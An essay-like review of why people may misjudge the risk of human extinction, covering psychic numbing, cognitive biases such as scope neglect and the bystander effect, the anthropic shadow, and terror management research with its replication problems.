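In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders extended the argument to the public. He argued that people assume every problem belongs to some group of specialists, with nuclear weapons belonging to politicians and the military. They first think that they are not allowed to interfere, and eventually that they need not worry. Anders replied that nobody is competent to handle the possible end of the world, so everyone has the same right to raise the alarm. He said that people were living in an age of "inability to fear", rather than the age of fear that the cliché described.

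Anders assumed the danger without estimating how likely a nuclear war was or showing that it would kill everyone, so his argument cannot show that anybody's probability is too low. His argument is about concern, and one can doubt that feelings have to match the size of a danger. Nobody grieves a million times as much for a million deaths as for one, yet governments run vaccination programmes because officials can read statistics. The limits of feeling do the most harm where people decide by feeling alone. This would not have reassured Anders, who also distrusted official calculations. He complained that they treated every loss as finite and left out the continued existence of the world.

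### Psychic numbing

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton came to a similar view. Many of the Hiroshima survivors he interviewed had stopped feeling anything while surrounded by the dead, which protected them from being overwhelmed. He later argued that something similar happens to people who have only heard about nuclear weapons. In a 2022 discussion with James Carroll about the war in Ukraine, Lifton defined psychic numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". He said that the mind shies away from destruction on an unprecedented scale, and that authorities often encourage this because they do not want people to be too aware of the danger.

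Lifton (1987) gives an example of such encouragement in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*. In 1956, the National Security Council and the Federal Civil Defense Administration asked a panel that included psychiatrists whether Americans would support policies that risked nuclear war. The panel warned that dwelling on annihilation would make people want to avoid nuclear war whatever the consequences, and recommended calm local discussions with fewer images of disaster. The plan was meant to make people less afraid so that they would accept more risk, although the panel also thought the public believed wild exaggerations. It attracted little enthusiasm, so it is evidence of what some officials wanted rather than of how people came to think.

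Lifton also listed illusions that made nuclear war seem less severe, such as the beliefs that it could be kept limited, that shelters would save people and that someone would rebuild the cities. By 1987 he thought most Americans were giving up these illusions.

Surveys from the period support part of this account. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of American adults. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske observes that people were in effect saying they had about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet they seldom worried about it, and most had never written to a politician,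 signed a petition or given money to a campaign.

They also described nuclear war with about twice as much abstract language as concrete detail, and talked more about ruined buildings than injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima spoke almost entirely of human suffering. Anders would have expected this, though people may also speak less vividly when a stranger questions them by phone.

The surveys are evidence against the idea that Americans thought nuclear war was very unlikely or easy to survive. They don't show that people expected extinction, since someone who lives near a target can expect to die without thinking that everyone else will. Concern and action were missing, and numbing is only one possible reason. Fiske points out that most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and that there was no evidence that they expected their actions on nuclear war to have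 any effect. Worrying about something you can't change has few benefits. She compares the public to a friend with cancer who went on with her normal life despite a one-in-three chance of dying, which some people called brave and others called denial.

Showing that people are numb requires evidence that they are suppressing a feeling. Lifton said in 2022 that complacency about nuclear weapons is never as great as it looks, because the image of a nuclear holocaust has never left people's minds. He may be right, but if calm people are assumed to be hiding their fear, no survey could count against him. Kahan warned about this circularity. Even if Lifton is right about other people, he could be wrong about the danger. In 1987 he wrote that even a relatively small number of nuclear weapons would probably annihilate everyone, which went far beyond what Martin thought the evidence supported.

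### Learning from what has happened

Cognitive psychologists have described ways that people underestimate a danger without suppressing any fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, collected many of them in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) and argued that they apply to extinction. He starts with availability, the reliance on whatever examples come easily to mind.

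His main example is flooding. People often refuse flood insurance even when government subsidies bring its price well below their expected losses. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains were "prisoners of their experience", who treated the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Dams and levees can increase the losses. They prevent small floods, which makes people feel safe, so more people build on the flood plain and the rare flood that gets through does far more damage. Suppose a town used to have a $1 million flood every ten years and now has a $10 million flood every fifty years. Though floods are rarer, the average yearly loss has doubled from $100,000 to $200,000.

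If people think about extinction in this way, they will underestimate its probability, because the worst disasters they know of left billions of survivors. But people may refuse insurance for reasons other than the beliefs Kates describes. A family might expect a large flood and still refuse insurance because it distrusts insurers or expects the government to pay for repairs.

A later experiment tested the effect of experience more directly. In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues asked students to choose between options such as a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Some students read a description of the odds. Others learned them by pressing buttons on a screen, each press showing one possible result, before making a single choice that counted. The rare large loss seemed less important to students who learned from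 experience. Under a third of them took the certain loss, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who read the odds.

The main reason was that the students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in all, so they sampled the gamble just seven or eight times. Someone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷). Students who saw no losses may have reasoned sensibly from a sample that happened to be misleading. Everyone's sample lacks losses in the case of human extinction, because nobody has seen it happen.

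People learn about extinction from books, films, scientists and campaigners rather than from experience, so this finding does not show that they underestimate the risk. They are more like the students who read a description, and people who read descriptions tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. Someone who never thinks about extinction may be relying on experience and underrate the risk, and someone who has just read a book about it may overrate it. The experiment might explain why specialists and the public disagree, but it does not show which is closer to the truth.

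Yudkowsky thinks hindsight adds to the problem. In an experiment based on a real legal case, participants judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those told that the flood had happened, 57% thought it so likely that the city had been negligent. Past disasters therefore look more predictable than they were, and people may conclude that they would see the next one coming. That would make them underestimate the risk of surprises more than the risk from dangers that scientists already recognise.

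### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Scope neglect affects how much people care about a risk rather than how likely they think it is. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) told people that migrating birds were drowning in oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group would pay only 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

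The usual explanation, which Yudkowsky takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, is that people picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and base what they would pay on how much that image upsets them. The number of birds barely changes the image. Another possibility is that people pay for the satisfaction of having done something good, and that a fixed amount is enough to get it.

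Defenders of such surveys have objected that the questionnaires also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population. The share was much less than 1% in the first version and only about 2% in the last, so people may reasonably have thought that all three losses were small. Each person also saw only one version, so nobody knowingly valued 200,000 birds at almost the same amount as 2,000.

Other studies found similar results when human lives were at stake. In one, the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, but the amount people would pay to remove it rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. Some researchers think concern grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of deaths, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If so, a disaster that killed all 8 billion people would cause only about a quarter more concern than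 one that killed 100 million, although it would kill 80 times as many.

This could lead people to give extinction too little priority. But it applies to every large disaster, so it should also lead them to neglect famines and world wars almost as badly.

### Waiting for someone else to move

Other people's behaviour can stop someone from acting even on a visible danger. In the late 1960s, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of those who waited alone, 75% reported it. When three real participants waited together, someone reported the smoke in only 38% of groups. If each of them had been as likely to act as a person alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of real participants reported it.

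Yudkowsky describes two reasons for this bystander effect. One is that responsibility is shared, so each person hopes someone else will deal with the problem. This reduces action without changing anybody's belief. The other is that people are unsure whether they are seeing an emergency and look to others for clues. Since everyone is trying to appear calm, everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. This second process makes people think a disaster is less likely. It closely resembles the cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe, except that here people reassure one another when they ought to be alarmed.

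Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about a supposed extinction risk may be judging the danger by other people's reactions in the same way. The comparison helps to explain why widespread calm is weak evidence of safety, but it explains less about how people respond to a danger they can't see for themselves. Someone who can't judge whether a new virus could kill everyone has a good reason to look at what virologists are doing.

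Crowds are often more helpful outside the laboratory. Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to help when more people were present. But one bystander can often make a difference in a street fight, while most people have no obvious way to intervene against an asteroid or a nuclear arsenal.

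The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener combined several of these ideas in his 2016 article "The Tragedy of the Uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking a little more. Societies can learn from that experience and agree on rules. Wiener argued that very rare catastrophes are harder to manage because societies don't get the experience. People have no examples to recall, so they think such catastrophes are less likely. They also become numb to deaths on that scale, so they are less concerned. The law fails to deter those who create the danger, because the disaster could bankrupt them or destroy the courts that would punish them. The law would fail in this way even if everyone judged the risk correctly.

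Wiener therefore expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, even though the public often worries more than experts about familiar dangers that make the news. That pattern would fit his theory, but it wouldn't prove the experts right, since self-selection among them could also produce it. Wiener didn't think every rare danger deserves a large response, because precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely. He argued for acting early because it would be impossible to learn from a first mistake.

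### Biases that make doom seem likelier

Some of the biases in Yudkowsky's list would raise estimates of extinction risk. The clearest is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a detailed story is more likely than a less detailed version of it. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the first group's estimates covered a suspension with or without an invasion.

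A detailed account of how the world ends could have the same effect. Suppose terrorists steal a virus from a particular laboratory, alter it to spread faster and release it at several airports. This story may seem more likely than "a disease kills everyone" because each step helps to explain the next, but every added step can only lower the probability. This mistake could have caused some of the errors Martin found in Schell.

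The same fallacy can make people feel too safe. Yudkowsky gives the example of being told not to worry about a danger for five separate reasons, when the failure of any one might be fatal. If each reason has a 90% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. Each added reason makes the list sound more convincing but lowers the chance that every reason holds. This applies only when every reason has to hold. If any one of the five would be enough, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 100,000.

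People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 52%. Any one of several causes would be enough for human extinction, including causes that nobody has thought of. People may therefore underestimate the total risk of extinction even while they overestimate the risk from each specific scenario.

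Feelings about a technology can push estimates either way. In experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, people who read about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power came to think it less risky, although what they had read gave no information about the risks. Reading that the risks were high made them think the benefits smaller. Yudkowsky says that he once made this mistake himself, when he expected enormous benefits from artificial intelligence and had no worries about it. Someone who dislikes a technology would make the opposite mistake. (A similar bias, solution aversion, leads people to doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy.)

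Overconfidence has no fixed direction either. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions, 42.6% of the answers fell outside them. Yudkowsky infers that when an expert puts a danger at a million to one, without statistics or a well-tested model, the odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He admits that this isn't an exact conversion, and it would fail badly as a general rule. If experts dismissed 100 different doomsday theories as a million to one, the rule would imply that about five of them were true. The experiments give a reason to distrust extreme confidence, whether people are sure of doom or of safety.

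### The anthropic shadow

Another argument that the risk is higher than it looks concerns the record of past disasters rather than psychology. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2010 that people can only observe histories in which they survived. They called the resulting gap the anthropic shadow and argued that it leads people to underestimate how often the deadliest disasters happen.

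If giant asteroids hit 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets and wipe out intelligent life on 450 of them, 550 planets still have someone to study the past. Only 50 of those, or about 9%, find an impact in their history, although the true chance of an impact was 50%. In general, if a disaster has a chance P of happening and a chance Q of killing everyone when it does, the share of surviving planets with such a disaster in their past is P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ). As Q approaches 1, this share falls to zero, however common the disaster is.

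The effect is large only for disasters that almost always kill everyone. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war during some period was 50%, and that such a war would cause extinction 1% of the time. Survivors would then find a war in their past 49.7% of the time, which is almost the same as the actual chance. Anyone who uses the shadow to explain away the absence of a nuclear war has to assume that a war would very probably have killed everyone.

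Some philosophers now doubt that the anthropic shadow causes any bias, even for the deadliest disasters. Teruji Thomas's "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024) argues against such a bias. Much of the disagreement is about whether one's own survival counts as evidence.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with no past impact want to know whether the chance of an impact was 50% or 10%. If it was 10%, 900 of the 1,000 planets escape and 10 of the 100 that are hit survive. Among the survivors, 98.9% have a clean record (900 of 910), compared with 90.9% if the chance was 50% (500 of 550). A clean record favours the lower figure by only 1.09 to 1, which is why it seems to offer little reassurance. But the planet was also more likely to have survivors if the chance was 10%, by 910 to 550, or 1.65 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8 to 1. The inhabitants would have reached the same answer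 by ignoring the shadow and comparing 900 escapes with 500.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that nobody could have observed their own extinction, so survival is not evidence about the risk. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad makes this hard to accept. A prisoner whose executioners all miss could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise treated humanity's long survival as evidence when they calculated upper limits on natural extinction risk. However, a short record of survival is weak evidence whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

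### From ordinary risks to extinction

The main objection to the psychological part of this case is that most of the findings come from ordinary risks. Researchers studied floods, small gambles, drowning birds and smoke in waiting rooms, and other writers applied the results to extinction by analogy. The analogy could fail in several ways. People who ignore flood risk have usually lived through smaller floods, but nobody has comparable experience of human extinction. Participants in the bird study were in no danger, whereas extinction would kill them and their children, and their concern about that might have little to do with the number of deaths.

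Research on nuclear weapons comes closest to studying how people judge a real extinction risk, but even there the evidence is thin. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Astrid Kause, Helen Fischer and colleagues (2026) searched for empirical studies published since the end of the Cold War, screening 18,505 articles and finding 256 that were suitable. They saw renewed interest in the subject, but no coherent research community yet and only some signs of progress beyond scattered, one-off studies. Most of the studies are about what people think of nuclear weapons and policies, so few can show whether people misjudge the chance of human extinction.

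Yudkowsky makes one claim about extinction itself, which is that disasters much larger than any in history, and extinction above all, seem to put people into a "different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child, he says, hear about a threat to everyone and reply that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive. He thinks they treat the end of the world as something from myths and films, where nobody really dies and anyone can make predictions without expertise. Treating the deaths as unreal would lower concern, while predicting without expertise could raise or lower the probability a person gives to extinction, depending on which stories they like.

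He calls this an anecdotal observation and says that in 2008 there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk. The remark about the species may also be a joke or a sincere moral view. Discussing extinction calmly does not prove indifference, just as doctors can discuss cancer calmly and still care about their patients.

An experiment could test the claim by asking different groups about disasters that would kill 50%, 90%, 99% or 100% of humanity. If Yudkowsky is right, people asked about the 100% disaster should be noticeably less concerned than those asked about the smaller ones, or should reason differently. If concern merely levels off as the death toll rises, ordinary scope neglect would be enough to explain it.

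## Whether fear of death raises or lowers belief in extinction

A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the person imagining it, so fear of death could affect what people believe about extinction, but writers disagree about the direction. Martin thought this fear led people to exaggerate the effects of nuclear war, while an influential theory in psychology implies that it should make them resist the idea that humanity will end. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on the dispute, though they measured other beliefs, not how likely people think extinction is.

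### Dying with everyone else

Martin observed that people in western culture avoid thinking about their own death. Thinking about nuclear war reminds them of it, so some people avoid that subject too. But he suggested that fear of death may also lead people to exaggerate the effects of nuclear war without realising it. He reasoned that their own death is especially threatening if they imagine other people staying alive and conscious, and that "somehow the death of everyone may be less threatening". Unlike psychic numbing, this would change what they believe about the danger.

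Martin also drew on Lifton, who argued in 1979 that children who learn about personal death and nuclear holocaust at roughly the same age may be unable to separate the two ideas. They would then equate death with annihilation, which would make it harder for them to cope with life and to work with others against nuclear war. This explanation requires only confusion, not a motive. It also implies that people who were already adults in 1945 should be less likely than younger people to think that a nuclear war would kill everyone. A survey could check this, but older people might also be less pessimistic because they had lived through a world war that most of humanity survived.

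Martin's third suggestion was guilt. People may be disturbed by the thought of surviving a war they did too little to prevent, and believing that nearly everyone would die spares them that thought. This can only affect people who would otherwise expect to survive, and most Americans in Fiske's surveys did not expect to survive. If Martin is right, the effect should be stronger in countries such as Australia, where he lived and where he expected most people to survive.

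Dying with everyone else may not be a comfort. Many dying people are glad that their children will live on, and some parents have given their lives to save their children. Even if universal death is less frightening, people would still need a plausible reason to believe it will happen, though in 1982 the overkill figures gave them one.

### Living on through others

Terror management theory starts from the same fear. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski developed it from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, as they explain in *Tales from the Crypt* (1998). Like other animals, humans want to stay alive, but they are intelligent enough to know that they will die. According to the theory, this knowledge would leave people too terrified to function if their cultures did not offer some hope of immortality, either literal, such as heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic, such as a great work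 or a fortune that outlasts its owner. People must meet their culture's standards to earn this immortality, so they defend those standards, and the beliefs behind them, against anyone who questions them.

Extinction would end most kinds of symbolic immortality, so people who hope to live on through their work, family or country have a motive to reject the idea that humanity will die out. The motive is weaker for someone who expects to go to heaven, and it may be absent in people who take comfort in nature. The encyclopedia entry *Immortality, Symbolic* describes a natural mode that depends on the natural world continuing after one's death. Nature could outlast humanity, so a conservationist might find extinction easier to accept than a novelist who hopes people will keep reading their books.

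To remind people of death, researchers usually have them write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what they think will happen to them when they die. A control group answers the same questions about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not fatal. In *Awareness and Athanasia*, Scott (2019) recounts an early experiment in which judges who had thought about death gave a prostitute an average penalty more than nine times as high as other judges did.

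Both predictions could be true of the same person. Martin's concerns how severe a nuclear war would be, whereas terror management theory gives people a reason to reject the end of humanity at any step leading to it. Suppose that fear of death leads a woman to lower her estimate of the chance of nuclear war from 30% to 20%, because she cannot bear to lose everything she hopes to leave behind. The same fear leads her to raise her estimate of the chance that such a war would kill everyone from 10% to 20%, because she would rather not die while others live. Her estimate of the extinction risk from war rises from 3% to 4%. Researchers who asked her only for this final figure would miss the two larger changes in opposite directions.

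### Souls, legacies and the end of humanity

*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) came closest to testing whether people resist the idea of extinction because it threatens their immortality. In five studies, participants read an article predicting the end of humanity and rated how much they agreed with it. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who did not. The second study, with 81 participants, also included an unrelated scientific article. Both groups accepted that article about equally, so the believers were not just more willing to agree with anything scientific. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes the individual studies.

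Researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe in a soul, and believers differ from other people in many other ways. Many belong to religions that teach that the world will end, so they may have accepted the article because it resembled what they already thought. It is also unclear how much religion protects people from fear of death. *The religious correlates of death anxiety* (2018), a statistical summary of earlier research, found only a weak tendency for more religious people to be less anxious about death. Ten of the 11 studies that tested for a curved relationship gave some support to an inverted U, in which moderately religious people are the most anxious.

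The last three studies are more informative because they tested the effect of a prompt. In the third study, some of the 80 participants first answered questions that led them to think about symbolic immortality. Soul believers who answered these questions agreed less with the article than those who did not. In the fourth, 144 participants thought about either symbolic immortality, their own death or severe dental pain. Soul believers who thought about symbolic immortality agreed with the article significantly less than soul believers in either other group.

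Soul believers who had thought about their own death accepted the article more readily than those who had thought about symbolic immortality. If fear of death automatically made people reject extinction, the first group should have resisted the article too. Defenders of the theory can reply that soul believers already believed in an afterlife, so a reminder of death gave them no reason to resist. The result doesn't support Martin either. That would require soul believers who had thought about death to accept extinction more readily than those who had thought about dental pain, but the researchers emphasised a different comparison.

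The fifth study, with 74 participants, set the end of humanity 50 to 200 years away, so that it would not kill the participants' friends and relatives or even their likely grandchildren. Belief in souls and thoughts of symbolic immortality still had the same effects. The delay also removes the comfort Martin described, because people who die long before the end of the world do not die with everyone else.

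Lifshin and colleagues therefore give some reason to think that people resist the idea of extinction more after thinking about what they will leave behind. This may have little to do with fear of death, since someone who has just described the mark they hope to leave on the world may feel inconsistent if they then agree that nobody will be around to see it. Agreement with an article is also an imprecise measure of belief, because a reader can find its reasoning poor and still think its conclusion fairly likely.

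### Prophecies and preppers

Reminders of death may raise or lower belief in the end of the world, depending on a person's religious views. In 2018, the psychologists Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance reported that such reminders strengthened apocalyptic beliefs based on religious prophecy among people high in religious fundamentalism and weakened them among people low in fundamentalism.

Thinking about death strengthened the fundamentalists' belief in the end of the world, but a prophecy in which God saves the faithful is almost the opposite of what Martin described. Believers expect to live forever, so when they defend the prophecy they also defend their own immortality, as terror management theory predicts. The less religious participants' responses are harder to interpret, because they may have been resisting the idea that humanity will end or only rejecting religion more firmly. In-Mind's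 *Death and deities* describes an experiment by Weisbuch, Seery and Blascovich in which thoughts of death made non-believers even less religious, though other studies of non-believers have had mixed results.

Fear of death may have no fixed effect on belief in extinction if reminders of death make people cling to whatever their group believes. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* offers some support for this. It combines 64 results from studies that varied both reminders of death and the social norm on people's minds. The norm changed the reminder's effect by about a third of a standard deviation, although corrections for publication bias made the estimate smaller. If so, thinking about death might make people more certain of extinction when their friends are pessimistic about it, and less certain when their friends are optimistic.

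A related proposal is that the end of the world appeals to people who feel their lives lack meaning. In *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge tested this on 141 students, threatening some students' sense of meaning and strengthening that of others. The students then read an apocalyptic article and rated four statements, including one that "witnessing a world-ending event during my lifetime is a realistic possibility". Students whose sense of meaning was threatened believed more strongly in the apocalypse, but only if they had already reported little meaning in their lives. Because the study compared a threat with a boost, the boost may have weakened belief while the threat had no effect.

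The second study, of 206 students, compared the threat with a control condition and measured beliefs about preparing for doomsday, for example by stockpiling guns and ammunition. Kaslon and colleagues expected the threat to strengthen these beliefs among cynical students, but it had no significant effect in that group. It weakened the beliefs of students who were not cynical. The measure was also unreliable, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 would mean no random error, which would shrink any real effect by about a quarter. Nor did it directly measure belief in extinction, since people who stockpile ammunition are planning to survive.

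### How long a nation will last

Scott came closer to measuring a belief about extinction by asking people how long their country would last. He reasoned that people who hope to live on through their country would expect it to last longer after thinking about death. He had 102 Canadian students write about either death or dental pain, fill out some unrelated questionnaires, and then mark how long Canada would exist on a line from 0 to 10,000 years.

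The planned analysis found no significant effect. Scott then looked at the 57 students who identified strongly with Canada. Those who had written about death gave an average of 5,251 years, compared with 2,985 for those who had written about dental pain. The difference of 0.81 standard deviations is large for psychology, but researchers who examine subgroups after the main test shows no effect will often find a difference by chance.

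Canada cannot outlast humanity, so anyone who expects it to last a long time should think that extinction is unlikely to come soon. If each group's average answer is treated as Canada's expected lifetime, and Canada has the same chance of ending every year, then its chance of ending within a century is 1.9% for the students who had thought about death and 3.3% for the others. Those figures are the highest extinction risks consistent with their answers. Thinking about death would therefore have lowered the maximum by about two-fifths, which is the direction terror management theory predicts. But the students may not have been thinking about extinction, since countries can also end through conquest or by breaking up.

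Scott's second study involved 272 Americans and also measured belief in an afterlife. Thinking about death had no significant overall effect, but it raised estimates by an average of 1,966 years among people who identified strongly with the United States and doubted there was an afterlife. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 106 to 3,827 years. Scott advises caution about this result because he measured afterlife beliefs at the end of the study, after the reminder of death had apparently changed some of them.

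He and two colleagues later published six studies, which Dolan describes in *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife* (2021). After an initial positive result, they failed to repeat it with another 116 Canadian students, which led them to consider afterlife beliefs. In four further studies, with 1,012 Americans in total, reminders of death increased how long people expected their country to last only if they identified strongly with it and did not strongly believe in an afterlife. This is better evidence than a single subgroup in a single study, but the researchers arrived at the explanation by trying to work out why their original prediction had failed.

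The results also seem to conflict with those of Lifshin and colleagues, who found that thoughts of symbolic immortality affected people who *did* believe in a soul. Both could be right, because Lifshin and colleagues prompted people to think about their legacy, whereas Scott reminded them of death and left them to find their own comfort. Religious people might take comfort in heaven unless they are prompted to think about their legacy.

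### Whether reminders of death work at all

Much of this research assumes that a few minutes of writing about death can change people's beliefs, but several attempts to confirm this have failed. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff tested whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more successful. They could not tell, because they failed to reproduce the effect of death reminders on people's defence of their worldview under any conditions.

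Smaller replication attempts also failed. NHH's *New publication in Meta-Psychology* summarises two experiments in which Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad failed to reproduce the effect of death reminders on patriotism with 101 participants. This is a particular problem for Scott's work, because he expected reminders of death to affect patriots most. *Not so terrifying after all?* reports another set of failed replications.

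Evidence also contradicts the theory behind the timing of these experiments. Researchers usually leave a gap between the reminder of death and the measurement because they think people suppress thoughts of death at first and the thoughts return later. Scott used his unrelated questionnaires partly to create such a gap. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife et al. (2025) studied how readily 3,447 people in 11 countries thought of death after a reminder. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that these thoughts came more readily straight after the reminder than after a delay.

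Published studies may also be misleading because journals prefer positive results. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) reviewed up to 825 studies of death reminders and corrected for this preference using several methods, which often disagreed. They concluded that some studies had probably detected real effects, but that most studies were too small and many individual results might be spurious. They advised future researchers to assume a correlation of 0.18 between the reminder and its effect, or a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations.

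Past studies averaged only about 28 people per group. If the true effect is 0.37 standard deviations, a study of that size will detect it just over a quarter of the time. With 200 people per group, which Chen and colleagues recommend, the chance rises to about 95%.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a blogger's reanalysis of their data, is more pessimistic. It estimates that only 11% of all studies of death reminders, including unpublished ones, would produce a significant result, with a plausible range of 5% to 21%. Because that range includes the 5% expected from chance alone, the blogger concludes that the published successes could all be false positives. This does not show that they are, and the blogger identifies 15 results too strong to be flukes, but warns that mistakes or fraud could have produced them. The blogger also argues that even 200 people per group would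 probably be too few.

These problems affect Scott's studies and the work on religious prophecy most directly. Lifshin and colleagues mainly prompted thoughts of symbolic immortality, and Kaslon and colleagues threatened people's sense of meaning, so failed replications of death reminders are not direct evidence against their findings. But their samples were small too. A study with 40 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.63 standard deviations, much larger than the effect size that Chen and colleagues recommend assuming.

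The evidence therefore slightly favours the view that thinking about one's legacy makes extinction harder to accept. None of it directly supports Martin's idea that people exaggerate a disaster because they would rather die with everyone else. But failed experiments on death reminders do not refute him, because he was describing a fear that lasts for years, and a few minutes of writing about death may add little to it.

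### An experiment that could separate the two predictions

Researchers could separate the predictions by varying when the disaster happens. Participants would read about a nuclear war and estimate the probability that nobody would be alive ten years later. Half would read about a war within the next 20 years, in which they might die, and half about a war 150 years from now. Before reading, half of each group would write about their own death and half about dental pain. The two accounts predict different effects of writing about death:

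| Account | War within 20 years | War in 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's fear-of-death hypothesis | Estimate rises | No change |
| Terror management theory | Estimate falls, mainly among people who doubt an afterlife | Estimate falls, mainly among people who doubt an afterlife |
| Both are right | The effects may cancel out | Estimate falls, mainly among people who doubt an afterlife |
| Death reminders do not work | No change | No change |

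Another group of participants should estimate how likely the war is, because fear might lower that estimate while raising estimates of the chance that everyone dies. The researchers should also ask about afterlife beliefs weeks before reminding participants of death, so that the reminder cannot change the answers.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that writing about death raises estimates for the near war by 0.37 standard deviations and has no effect on estimates for the distant one. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would require about 235 people in each of the four groups, or 940 in all. That is nearly 12 times as many as in Lifshin's third study. Comparing people who believe in an afterlife with people who don't would require even more people.

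Researchers could also directly test Martin's premise that dying is less frightening if everyone else dies too. They could ask some people to imagine dying in a war that most of humanity survives, ask others to imagine dying in a war that kills everyone, and have both groups rate how frightening their own death seems. If both groups are equally frightened, dying with everyone offers no comfort that could bias people's beliefs. If the second group is less frightened, the researchers would still need to show that the people who find dying with everyone most comforting are also the most likely to believe that a nuclear war would leave no survivors.

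## Whether alarm leads people to act or excuses them from acting

Two of the reasons on Martin's list involve opposite motives. Campaigners exaggerate the effects of nuclear war to get other people to act, and other people accept the exaggeration because they don't want to act.

When a warning gets no response, a campaigner describes a bigger danger, and keeps enlarging it until somebody responds. Martin thought this made sense in many situations, since a person who ignores a call of "Fire!" may respond to a louder one. But he thought the threat of nuclear war, even when stated very conservatively, was already more than enough to justify action. In his view, people did nothing because they lacked a way to take part, not because they needed more alarm, so he wanted the peace movement to offer a strategy that made sense to people who had not yet joined it.

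The passive listener sees nuclear war as so terrible and so far outside anyone's control that working for peace looks pointless. Accepting the worst account lets the listener justify, perhaps unknowingly, doing nothing and not thinking about the subject. Martin concluded that activists might mobilise more people by describing the danger in milder terms, and that they should talk less about the danger and more about what people can do in their daily lives.

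If he was right about both groups, each could make the other worse. Campaigners exaggerate, listeners take the exaggeration as a better reason to give up, and campaigners conclude that the warning was still too weak.

The second explanation is incomplete, however. Believing that a war would kill everyone makes it pointless to build shelters or plan for the aftermath, but it makes preventing the war more important. Suppose a campaign could cut the chance of war from 30% to 29%. If a war would kill 450 million people, the campaign would save 4.5 million lives on average. If it would kill all of the roughly 4.5 billion people alive in 1982, the campaign would save 45 million. People who believe the worst account therefore have ten times as strong a reason to join, and are excused from joining only if they also think the campaign will achieve nothing.

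Testing all this means finding out separately whether wanting to act (or not to act) changes what people believe and whether their beliefs affect what they do.

### Believing what suits a course of action

Some of the best evidence about campaigners comes from debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele reported in 2022 that debaters at two international competitions came to think that factual claims favouring their assigned side were more likely to be true. The debaters' earlier opinions cannot explain this, because they did not choose their sides. The effect persisted after a debate of about an hour, in which they heard the opposing arguments.

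Someone who starts by exaggerating strategically may therefore end up believing the exaggeration. The debaters had little time to prepare, whereas campaigners may repeat the same case for years. But people who know the subject also challenge campaigners' factual claims. None of this research involved extinction either, so the size of any such effect on campaigners is unknown.

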